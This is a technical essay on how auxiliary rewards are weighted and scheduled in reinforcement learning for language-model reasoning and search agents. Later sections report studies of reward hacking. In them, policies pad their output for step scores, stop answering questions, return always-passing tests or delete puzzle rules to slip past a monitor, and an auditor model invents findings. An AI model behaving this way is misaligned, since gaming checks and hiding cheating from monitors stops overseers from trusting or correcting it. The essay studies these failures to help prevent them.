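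Even a harmful habit can persist if nearly every rollout has it. If 99% of rollouts begin with the same kind of note, then in 85% of groups of 16 every rollout begins with one, and GRPO has no rollout without the note to compare them with.

The penalty for moving away from the reference policy might undo some habits. But in Atom-Searcher, the reference seems to be the fine-tuned model, which already writes the units. He and colleagues switched the penalty off. Atom-Searcher's auxiliary weight reaches zero only at the last step, so there is no period of outcome-only training in which habits could fade. Its penalty for broken formatting never declines. The finished policy still wrote the same four units in every turn of the aircraft-engine example.

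Useful habits can also disappear. Kim and colleagues' chess model had learned to choose the move it rated highest, but did so less often after training on outcomes alone. Maniparambil and colleagues similarly saw backtracking drop sharply under ordinary reinforcement learning. After a reasoning reward ends, a model can therefore keep harmless clutter but lose behaviour that made its reasoning sound.

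Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, train legal models with six auxiliary rewards, one at a time, for qualities such as correct citation format and citing statutes that exist. They regularly test the policy on a separate development set and end an auxiliary reward when the best score so far has improved by less than a set amount over the last few tests. They then try to undo what the policy has learned since the best checkpoint of that period by restoring the whole training state from that checkpoint. After the sixth reward, training continues on the main reward alone.

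Suppose five tests give scores of 70, 74, 75, 75 and 73, and the reward continues only if the best score rises by at least 1 point over two tests. Neither of the last two tests beat the 75 from the third, so the program ends the reward after the fifth test and returns to the fourth checkpoint. This removes any habit the policy picked up after the fourth test but keeps earlier ones. A habit that doesn't affect the development score won't trigger the rule. The reinforcement learning stage raised Qwen3-8B's average on a Chinese legal benchmark from 0.767 to 0.779, but that gain is the combined effect of the main reward, all six auxiliary rewards and the schedule.

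### Fixed, late and adaptive schedules

The linear schedule depends only on the step number and the planned length of the run. At step 100, the weight is 0.25 in a run of 200 steps and 0.375 in a run of 400, even if the two policies are equally good. A policy that learns quickly keeps receiving corrections it no longer needs, and a slow one loses them while it still fails most questions.

Others have kept the weight fixed while doubting that it should be. Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, introduced RLSP, or reinforcement learning via self-play, in February 2025:

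reward = α × correctness + (1 − α) × exploration score

They write that α should be "tuned and decayed over time" but set it to 0.8 throughout for simplicity. Lowering α would give the exploration score more weight as training goes on. They probably meant to give it less, since they value that score most at the start, when correct answers are rare.

Ye and colleagues' simplest exploration score is −C divided by the length of the response, where C is a constant. Going from 500 to 1,000 tokens gains C/1,000, and the next 500 tokens gain only a third as much, so the incentive weakens by itself as responses grow. In many cases the models still learned to repeat themselves to raise the score, so the researchers also used GPT-4o to score creativity and effort. RLSP raised a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 70.2% to 73.4% on MATH problems, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from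 13.3% to 23.3% on AIME 2024, or three more problems out of 30. Both comparisons are with the model before reinforcement learning, so they do not show what the exploration score added or whether a changing weight would have done better.

TIRESRAG-R1 keeps its auxiliary rewards at nearly full strength for most of training:

reward = F1 + a × (0.6 × thinking + 0.3 × sufficiency + 0.3 × reflection)

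a = 1 / (1 + exp((t − 0.9T)/10))

Here t is the current step and T the last one. Qwen3-8B scores the thinking from 0 to 1 and decides whether the rollout contains enough information to support the correct answer. The reflection reward is 1 if the policy corrects a wrong answer and −1 if it changes a right one to a wrong one. In a run of 200 steps, the auxiliary weight a is still above 0.999 halfway through, then falls to 0.5 at step 180 and 0.12 at the end. The drop takes the same number of steps regardless of the run's length, so in a short run the auxiliary rewards never switch off completely.

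He and colleagues chose this schedule because they feared that training would improve the auxiliary scores at the expense of the answer. They also compared it with other schedules, which makes theirs the closest test of Atom-Searcher's design. Linear decay did worst, with an average loss of 2.35 points in exact-match accuracy, and they suggest that it withdrew the auxiliary rewards too early. Fixed weights were stable but not the best. The late drop ranked first or second on all four benchmarks.

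This is only weak evidence against the linear schedule. With 500 questions on three benchmarks and 125 on the fourth, the standard error of the difference is up to 2 points, not counting variation between training runs. The three scores also apply to whole rollouts rather than units.

*Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) points the other way, though it concerns the weight on a teacher model's guidance instead of a judge's score. Adapting that weight to the student's ability gave an average success rate of 69.7% on three sets of tasks, compared with 63.5% for linear decay, 62.2% for a cosine curve and 57.2% for a step. But shortening the linear schedule from 80 to 20 raised its average to 68.3%, so most of the adaptive method's lead over linear decay came from comparing it with a slow schedule. Lengths of 40 and 60 gave 59.6% and 63.3%, an uneven pattern that suggests differences of a few points may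 be due to chance.

A third approach adjusts the reward weights according to measured progress. In *DHRCL*, Wang, Li and Cheng (2026) train models to write programs in three stages, which emphasize valid syntax, then successful execution, then passing tests. A stage ends when the last eight validation results show no reliable upward trend at two checks in a row. During the syntax stage, the reward for successful execution has a weight equal to the average syntax score, so this auxiliary weight rises as the policy improves. The reward for passing tests keeps its full weight throughout.

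Their ablation is a good model for work on unit scores. It compares a fixed sum of the rewards, stages of preset length, and stages that follow validation results. Every configuration uses the same rewards, optimizer and training budget, and is run with three random seeds. But programs compute all of these rewards, so the experiment can't show when a judge's noise begins to outweigh its benefit.

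Kim and colleagues adapt the weights within the reasoning reward. They keep a running average of the model's score on each kind of chess claim and compute

weight of a claim type ∝ exp((1 − average score) / temperature)

If the model averages 0.9 on identifying captures and 0.4 on estimating win rates, a temperature of 0.5 gives them weights of 0.27 and 0.73. This adaptive version improved on fixed weights, mainly for the harder kinds of claim. The total weight on reasoning stays constant, so the method shifts weight toward weak skills without shifting any from reasoning to the outcome reward. A judge's low average for one kind of unit would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the policy is weak at it or that the judge's scores are too low.

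The reasons for decay also vary. *Self-Credit* (2026) starts with a strong penalty for repeated failed searches and weakens it later so that the agent explores more. Deng and colleagues instead treat the early phase as the time for exploration. *RSPO* (2026) avoids the question of timing by using step-level rewards to guide part of the exploration, then updating the final policy on the resulting rollouts with outcome rewards only. A noisy step-level score can therefore affect which attempts the policy learns from, but not the reward those attempts receive.

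### Shaping that preserves the best policy

There is a way to add a second reward that leaves the best policy unchanged at any weight. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999 for what they called potential-based reward shaping. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, which might be an estimate of the chance of success from there. Each step from s to the next state s′ then earns an extra

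β × (γΦ(s′) − Φ(s))

where β is the weight and γ discounts later rewards. Language model training usually sets γ to 1. The extra rewards over a rollout with n steps then form a telescoping sum, in which neighbouring terms cancel:

β × [(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁))] = β × (Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀))

If the final state always has a potential of 0, the total is −βΦ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. The table shows this for two invented rollouts with β = 1.

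| Rollout | Potentials | Extra rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plan, useful search, right answer | 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0 | +0.4, +0.3, −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Good plan, misread page, wrong answer | 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0 | +0.4, −0.5, −0.1 | −0.2 |

The extra rewards change both rollouts' totals by the same amount, so they can't make a worse policy look better. This holds even if the potentials are inaccurate, as long as the value added on reaching a state is also the value subtracted on leaving it. If GRPO gives each rollout a single total reward, subtracting the group mean cancels the extra rewards. They can help only in an algorithm that credits steps separately.

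*Tev* (2026) compares a progress-based reward of this general kind with one that adds the value of each state directly. When values are added directly, an agent that stays for ten steps in a state worth 0.6 collects 6 points, whereas a reward based on differences in potential would give it nothing. The direct version produced longer rollouts, and more of them reached the length limit before submitting an answer. The progress reward raised the success rate by 4 percentage points over outcome rewards alone.

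Atom-Searcher's judge adds its score once, for the finished rollout, and nothing later subtracts it. Different rollouts for the same question therefore receive different totals, so adding the score can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy answers 70% of questions correctly with an average score of 0.5, and another answers 60% with an average score of 0.9. The second earns the higher expected reward whenever the score's weight is above 0.2, which under the linear schedule is the first 60% of training. After that, the more accurate policy earns more, but a model that has learned the second policy must switch during the remaining 40%.

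The 1999 guarantee also concerns the best possible policy, which a finite training run may not reach. *PhysEDA* (2026), which applies shaping to chip design, warns that a strong early signal can still steer the policy towards states that score well under the potential but not under the real objective. It therefore lowers the weight along a cosine curve, although in a shorter fine-tuning run this did no better than a small constant weight.

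### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to compare constant, falling and rising weights for unit-level scores with all else equal. He et al. come closest, but they scored whole rollouts and did not test a rising weight.

A fair comparison would start every run from the same fine-tuned model, which already writes units, and use the same judge, questions and number of updates. The average auxiliary weight should also be the same in every run. Otherwise, one schedule might do better only because it puts a higher or lower weight on the judge's reward overall.

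| Schedule | Weight of the unit score |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0 |
| Constant | 0.25 |
| Falling | 0.5 to 0 |
| Rising | 0 to 0.5 |
| Late drop | 0.28 until 90% of training, then 0 |

If Deng and colleagues are right, the falling weight should do best and the rising one worst. If the two do equally well, the timing doesn't matter. The weight cancels in tied groups, which could hide an effect of timing, so researchers should repeat the four schedules that use the judge, leaving its scores out of those groups.

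With three random seeds, this makes 27 runs. If accuracy varies by about 1 point between runs, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 0.8 points, so the experiment could detect a gap of about 2 points but not much less. Continuing each run for a while on outcome rewards alone would show which habits fade. Deleting the units that remain and rerunning the policy would show whether they still affect the answer.

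## How noise and exploitation corrupt the auxiliary reward

Lowering the judge's weight limits the harm from its errors, but the harm also depends on the kind of error. Random errors raise a score as often as they lower it, so they cancel out over many rollouts and mainly slow learning. Systematic errors follow some trait of the text, such as length or a confident tone, and push the policy in the same direction at every update, so more training makes the result worse.

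### The cost of random errors

In an earlier example, half of the rollouts used a step that raised the chance of success from 10% to 30%. Suppose the answer checker gives the wrong verdict 40% of the time, at random. Rollouts with the step then earn the reward 46% of the time and rollouts without it 42%, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 4.

Training still favours the step on average, but the gap takes about 2,500 rollouts to reach two standard errors with the faulty checker, compared with about 60 with an accurate one. At Atom-Searcher's batch size of 512, 2,500 rollouts is about five updates. If half of the checker's verdicts were wrong, the gap would vanish, and if more than half were wrong, training would discourage the step.

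Random errors in a judge's scores matter most in tied groups. The resulting updates cancel out on average, but each one still moves the parameters and can disturb what the policy learned from other groups.

### How a small bias spreads

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which behaviours spread under GRPO. A behaviour's gain per batch is

gain in log-weight = k × share of rollouts × average advantage

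where k is a constant of the training recipe and the log-weight is the logarithm of the behaviour's relative probability. A rare behaviour therefore spreads slowly at first, even if the reward strongly favours it.

Suppose a judge scores reasoning from 0 to 1 and adds 0.1 whenever a passage sounds confident, even if its reasoning is flawed. If the judge's score has a weight of 0.5, this adds 0.05 to the total reward. If rewards within a group have a standard deviation of 0.25, confident rollouts get an advantage 0.2 higher than the others. The table shows how the share of confident rollouts changes from a starting value of 10%, with k set to 0.5 and 512 rollouts per update.

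| Updates | Rollouts so far | Share that sound confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 25 | 12,800 | 16% |
| 50 | 25,600 | 31% |
| 75 | 38,400 | 60% |
| 100 | 51,200 | 80% |

The policy hasn't become better at reasoning. If the errors were random but the same size, confident rollouts would have no advantage on average, and their share would fluctuate around 10%.

Random variation can hide such a bias in any one update. With 51 confident rollouts out of 512, a gap of 0.05 is only about 1.4 standard errors. Over 20 updates, the same gap is about six standard errors, so the bias has a more consistent effect as the extra data averages out random errors.

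The bias is also stronger in tied groups. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, an extra 0.1 in a rollout's score raises its advantage by 0.67, more than three times as much as before. Lowering the weight doesn't change this. Counting the judge's score only when the answer is right, as some gated rewards do, would not remove the bias, because the score would still rank one correct rollout above another.

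The same calculation applies to a judge that overrates long passages. In *Cliff* (2026), a teacher model's judgments of the reasoning supply part of the training signal. Responses were generally longer than with ordinary GRPO, and their length spiked early in training. *Cliff* interprets this as deeper exploration, but a teacher that overrated length would produce a similar curve. The teacher's verdicts matched the answer checker's in 85% to 90% of cases, but a teacher can agree with the checker about which answers are right and still prefer the longest of them.

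*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces such biases to compression. A scorer has to reduce many qualities to one number, and traits that are easy to detect, such as length or formatting, can dominate it. Early in training, high scores tend to go with good work. Later, the policy produces text unlike anything the scorer learned from, and scores diverge from quality.

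### Training on deliberately bad rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested random reward errors in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and flipped 40% of the rewards. Accuracy still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when every reward was correct.

They also tried a reward that ignored the answer and depended only on phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First, I need to". Accuracy peaked at over 70%. On open-ended tasks, they then combined this phrase reward with a noisy reward model's scores, and performance improved. The phrase reward compensated for some good responses that the reward model had scored too low, which is what Deng and colleagues mean by calibration.

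A reward for stock phrases can't teach mathematics. A model that goes from 5% to 70% when trained on such a reward almost certainly had most of the mathematical ability already, and the phrases led it into a style of answer that used this ability. The phrase reward also loses its effect once every rollout contains the phrases.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 points, against 29.1 with correct rewards. Qwen also came to reason in program code, without running it, in over 90% of its responses, up from 65%. Shao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's clipping favours whatever the model was already likely to do, even when the reward carries no information. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from spurious rewards, perhaps because they had less hidden ability to bring out.

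The slowdown from random errors follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any model. The near-full recovery with 40% of rewards flipped and the success of the phrase reward were found in Qwen models, so they are weaker evidence about other models. Atom-Searcher also starts from a Qwen2.5 model, so a gain from its judge would not by itself show that the judge scored the units accurately.

### Why adding up step scores invites padding

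Process reward models provide the clearest example of a policy exploiting scores for its reasoning. Adding up the scores of later steps favours longer responses, a weakness VeriGate shares. The extra steps need not be part of a solution.

Suppose a scorer gives 0.7 to each line of algebra, where mistakes are possible, and 0.9 to each harmless remark about how to approach the problem. If the auxiliary reward is the sum of these scores, twenty remarks with no solution receive 18, while a five-line solution receives 3.5.

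*Stop Summation* found similar behaviour. With summed scores, the policy learned to write steps that discussed the problem without solving it, and training collapsed almost immediately. The paper's proposed method, PURE, uses the lowest of the remaining scores instead of their sum. The five-line solution is then worth 0.7 and the twenty remarks 0.9. This removes the reward for length, but the empty remarks still score slightly higher than the solution.

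The minimum delayed the hacking but did not stop it. Later in training, policies trained only with the scorer began putting a whole response into one step or writing no solution, which left little for the scorer to penalize.

In their first account of PURE, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,000 MATH problems with three kinds of reward. Adding rewards for correct answers on a tenth of the data limited reward hacking enough for training to stay stable for 500 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the averages recomputed from the individual scores.

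| Reward | AMC | Average of the other four benchmarks | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step scores only | 60.0 | 45.4 | 48.3 |
| Correct answers only | 60.0 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Step scores, with correct answers on a tenth | 82.5 | 46.0 | 53.3 |

Cheng and colleagues report 49.3% for step scores alone and conclude that these slightly beat correct answers, but their individual benchmark scores show a tie. The 5-point gain from mixing the two comes almost entirely from AMC, a set of 40 problems on which the mixture solved nine more. On the other four benchmarks, it leads by less than a point. The evidence that adding a small share of correct answers stabilizes training is therefore clearer than the evidence that it raises accuracy. All three runs also use the same Qwen base model.

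Checking answers on a tenth of the problems may be enough to discourage the exploit, because a policy that stops solving problems loses the answer reward wherever a checker is active and has no obvious way to tell which problems those are. Atom-Searcher checks every answer, so this protection should be stronger there as long as the outcome reward makes up enough of the total.

### Thinking tags in search agents

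In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to Atom-Searcher's. They rebuilt Search-R1, an agent that answers questions by searching a stored copy of Wikipedia, and trained it with two prompts. One required the agent to reason inside thinking tags each time it received new information, and the other let it search or answer directly.

With the first prompt, the agent began to add more and more thinking tags, its reasoning grew out of control, and its performance collapsed. In the 10 training steps before the collapse, the number of tags had a correlation of 0.43 with the reward, compared with about −0.05 in a stable run. Those 10 steps were chosen because a collapse followed, so they are weak evidence that the tags caused it. But the direct prompt was both more stable and more accurate, raising the average over seven benchmarks from 40.3%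 to 42.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 28.9% to 29.7% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

The form of the outcome reward also mattered. The next experiment used the direct prompt and compared F1 with exact match, which gives a reward of 1 for the reference answer and 0 for anything else. The table shows average results in percent.

| Reward in training | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
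|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| F1 with two small penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

Training on F1 gave worse results than training on exact match, even when the results were scored by F1. The agent had learned to avoid answering, which earned 0, the same as a wrong answer. When training collapsed, the share of questions it answered fell sharply, while its accuracy on those it did answer held fairly steady. Xu and colleagues fixed this by subtracting 0.1 from the reward if the agent never searched and 0.1 if it never answered.

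Agents trained on F1 also gave answers that were about 18% longer. F1 can reward hedging, as the aircraft-engine question shows. If the policy assigns equal probability to the two engine families, naming one scores either 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. The answer "Pratt & Whitney F100 or General Electric F110" has seven words and shares three with either reference, so it scores 2 × 3 / (7 + 3) = 0.6 under F1 but would score 0 under exact match.

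Atom-Searcher also combines tagged reasoning in every turn, an F1 reward, and GRPO, which was the least stable of the three algorithms in this study. GRPO's final accuracy of 43.3% was still close to the best, 43.7%. Unlike Search-R1, Atom-Searcher also rewards the content of the tags. Yet Deng and colleagues report no collapse, possibly because fine-tuning had already taught the policy the format and a rollout with a broken format earns −1. If a missing answer counts as a broken format, it earns less than a wrong answer in the correct format.

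Stacking also raises the reward less in Atom-Searcher if repeated units share a grade, since five planning passages then score no higher than one good one. The policy can still increase its reward by adding a new kind of unit that the judge grades generously. If three kinds have grades of 2, 2 and 3, adding a risk note graded 4 raises the average from 2.33 to 2.75. At the start of training, without rescaling, the note would add 0.21 to the reward, as much as a 0.42 rise in F1.

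### Which pressure makes a unit more common

Search-R1's reward did not mention thinking tags, yet their number rose. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how this can happen with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can read off the text,

change in the trait's average level = covariance of ω and the trait

where ω is a response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. If 20% of rollouts contain a risk note and the update makes each of those 5% more likely, the covariance is 0.2 × 1.05 − 0.2 = 0.01, and the share rises to 21%. The note doesn't have to cause the higher reward. It only has to appear in the rollouts that earn it.

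One experiment trained a model with half a billion parameters to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The reward contained no errors, but the model had learned to earn it by agreeing with the suggestions, which was easier than calculating.

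Under the equation, the starting model also limits which traits can spread, because a trait that never appears cannot be selected. Atom-Searcher's fine-tuning puts labelled units into the policy's reasoning from the start, so reinforcement learning has many to select from.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines which training pressures make a trait spread. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, quantifies these pressures so that researchers can test rival explanations against measurements. For Atom-Searcher, the rival explanations would be that a unit becomes common because it improves the answer, because the judge scores it highly, or because it tends to appear with correct formatting.

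When the total reward is a sum of components, the reward gap between rollouts with and without a unit also splits into one gap per component. The table shows this split for two units, using invented figures and a judge's weight of 0.5.

| Unit | Right answers, with and without | Judge's score, with and without | Gap from the outcome | Gap from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic risk note | 51%, 50% | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
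| Check of a second web page | 60%, 45% | 0.55, 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.025 |

The judge accounts for 95% of the pressure towards the risk note, but only 25% of the pressure towards the second page. Even at a weight of 0.1, it would account for more than two-thirds of the pressure towards the note. Researchers could compute such a table from ordinary training logs if they compare rollouts for the same question. Units that grow mostly because of the judge are the ones to check for empty content.

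These gaps show what selection favours, but not whether a unit improves the work. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) comes closer to measuring that improvement. In its experiment, an agent from before reinforcement learning and one from after it share a single rollout and divide four roles between them: reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing queries and extracting the answer. The experiment runs all 16 combinations to calculate each role's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over every order in which the trained version could take over the roles.

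In Search-R1 agents, writing better queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. Small base models relied on reasoning and search decisions working together. In larger models and models that already gave well-formed answers, more of the gain came from extracting the answer. The same reward can therefore train different skills in different models, so a higher score for a search agent does not prove that its reasoning improved.

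### Better scorers, and audits they cannot influence

Retraining the scorer on fresh rollouts can correct a bias if the labelers don't share it. In the confident-prose example, about a third of the rollouts sound confident after 50 updates, so annotators would have plenty of empty but confident passages to mark down. But if the labels come from another language model that also favors confident prose, retraining preserves the bias. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that policies and scorers that keep adapting to each other may develop the same blind spots.

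A scorer can also become less useful as the policy learns. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that catches misbehaviour early in training may miss it later if its verdicts are part of the reward. Rewarding visible reasoning for its appearance can make that reasoning less informative to the model's overseers.

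Using several scorers reduces random error more reliably than bias. If four scorers make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. If all four overrate confident prose by 0.1, their average does too. If only one does, the bias falls to 0.025. A varied panel, such as a language model and a program that reruns calculations, should therefore reduce error more than four judges from one model family.

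Comparing rollouts may be safer than grading each one alone. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) trains a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. Two rewards that scored each investigation separately failed because the model learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same target was more robust, although the training also needed harmless targets to keep false alarms low. Atom-Searcher's judge grades each rollout alone, and a comparative version would suit GRPO, which uses only differences within a group. But comparison can't remove a bias that the judge applies to both rollouts.

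Auditors need a measure that is not part of the reward. If the unit score rises while accuracy on held-out tasks stays flat, that is a warning sign, although accuracy cannot be used to detect habits that leave the answer unchanged, such as writing an empty verification passage. Logging each part of the reward separately also helps. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an agent for office work whose total reward, after penalties for faults such as malformed tool calls, rose from 58.9% to 80.2%. The task reward alone rose only from 69.3% to 80.3%, so about half of the apparent progress came from avoiding penalties.

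### Confining the updates from detected hacks

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a penalty can mislead both the policy and the people auditing it. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model returns a program and a test for it, and earns the reward if the program passes. The model can cheat by returning a test that always passes, or by deleting the rule that each number may appear only once. The monitor detected only the first cheat.

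The policy used the first cheat in most rollouts when there was no penalty. Adding a penalty stopped that cheat, but the policy learned to delete the rule instead, which it did in about 26% of rollouts without the monitor detecting it. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

A simpler experiment produced an effect similar to the bias towards confident prose. A small model answered questions such as the colour of a banana and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for each emphatic word such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor flagged all of these words except "indeed". When training penalized flagged words, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently.

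Their alternative, gradient routing adapter fine-tuning or GRAFT, leaves the reward alone and uses the monitor to decide which parameters learn from a rollout:

1. Freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons, one to keep and one to discard.
2. Generate rollouts with both sets active.
3. If the monitor flags a rollout, update only the set to discard. Otherwise update both.
4. Between these updates, train the set to keep on its own, in a separate environment where cheating is impossible.
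5. After training, remove the set to discard.

A rollout that escapes the monitor earns no more than one that doesn't, so the policy has no incentive to hide its cheating. In the arithmetic puzzle, up to 38% of rollouts used the first cheat while both sets were active. Removing the second set brought all cheating close to zero, including the kind the monitor couldn't detect. After the removal, the model honestly solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than it had before reinforcement learning. A version that updated both sets on every rollout still cheated about 22% of the time after the removal, so the drop depended on the routing.

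Ward and colleagues suggest that a policy that already earns reward from the detected cheat has less incentive to discover another. This also depends on the starting model. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on data that included some cheating, so that it cheated in 4.7% of rollouts, giving reinforcement learning some cheating to reinforce.

GRAFT often performs worse on the intended task than a penalty does, possibly because some useful skill ends up in the neurons that get removed. If every rollout cheats, no honest behaviour remains to reinforce. The researchers chose the experimental tasks because penalties fail on them, and their reinforcement learning runs used simple rules as monitors. A language model acting as judge may behave differently.

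Atom-Searcher would need a further change, because its judge gives grades and GRAFT requires a yes-or-no flag. A monitor could, for example, flag verification passages that accept a planted wrong answer. But if the judge's grades still count toward the reward, unflagged rollouts will carry its bias into the neurons that remain. Using the judge only to route updates would remove this source of bias, but it would also remove the credit for sound reasoning in failed rollouts, which is why Deng and colleagues added the judge.
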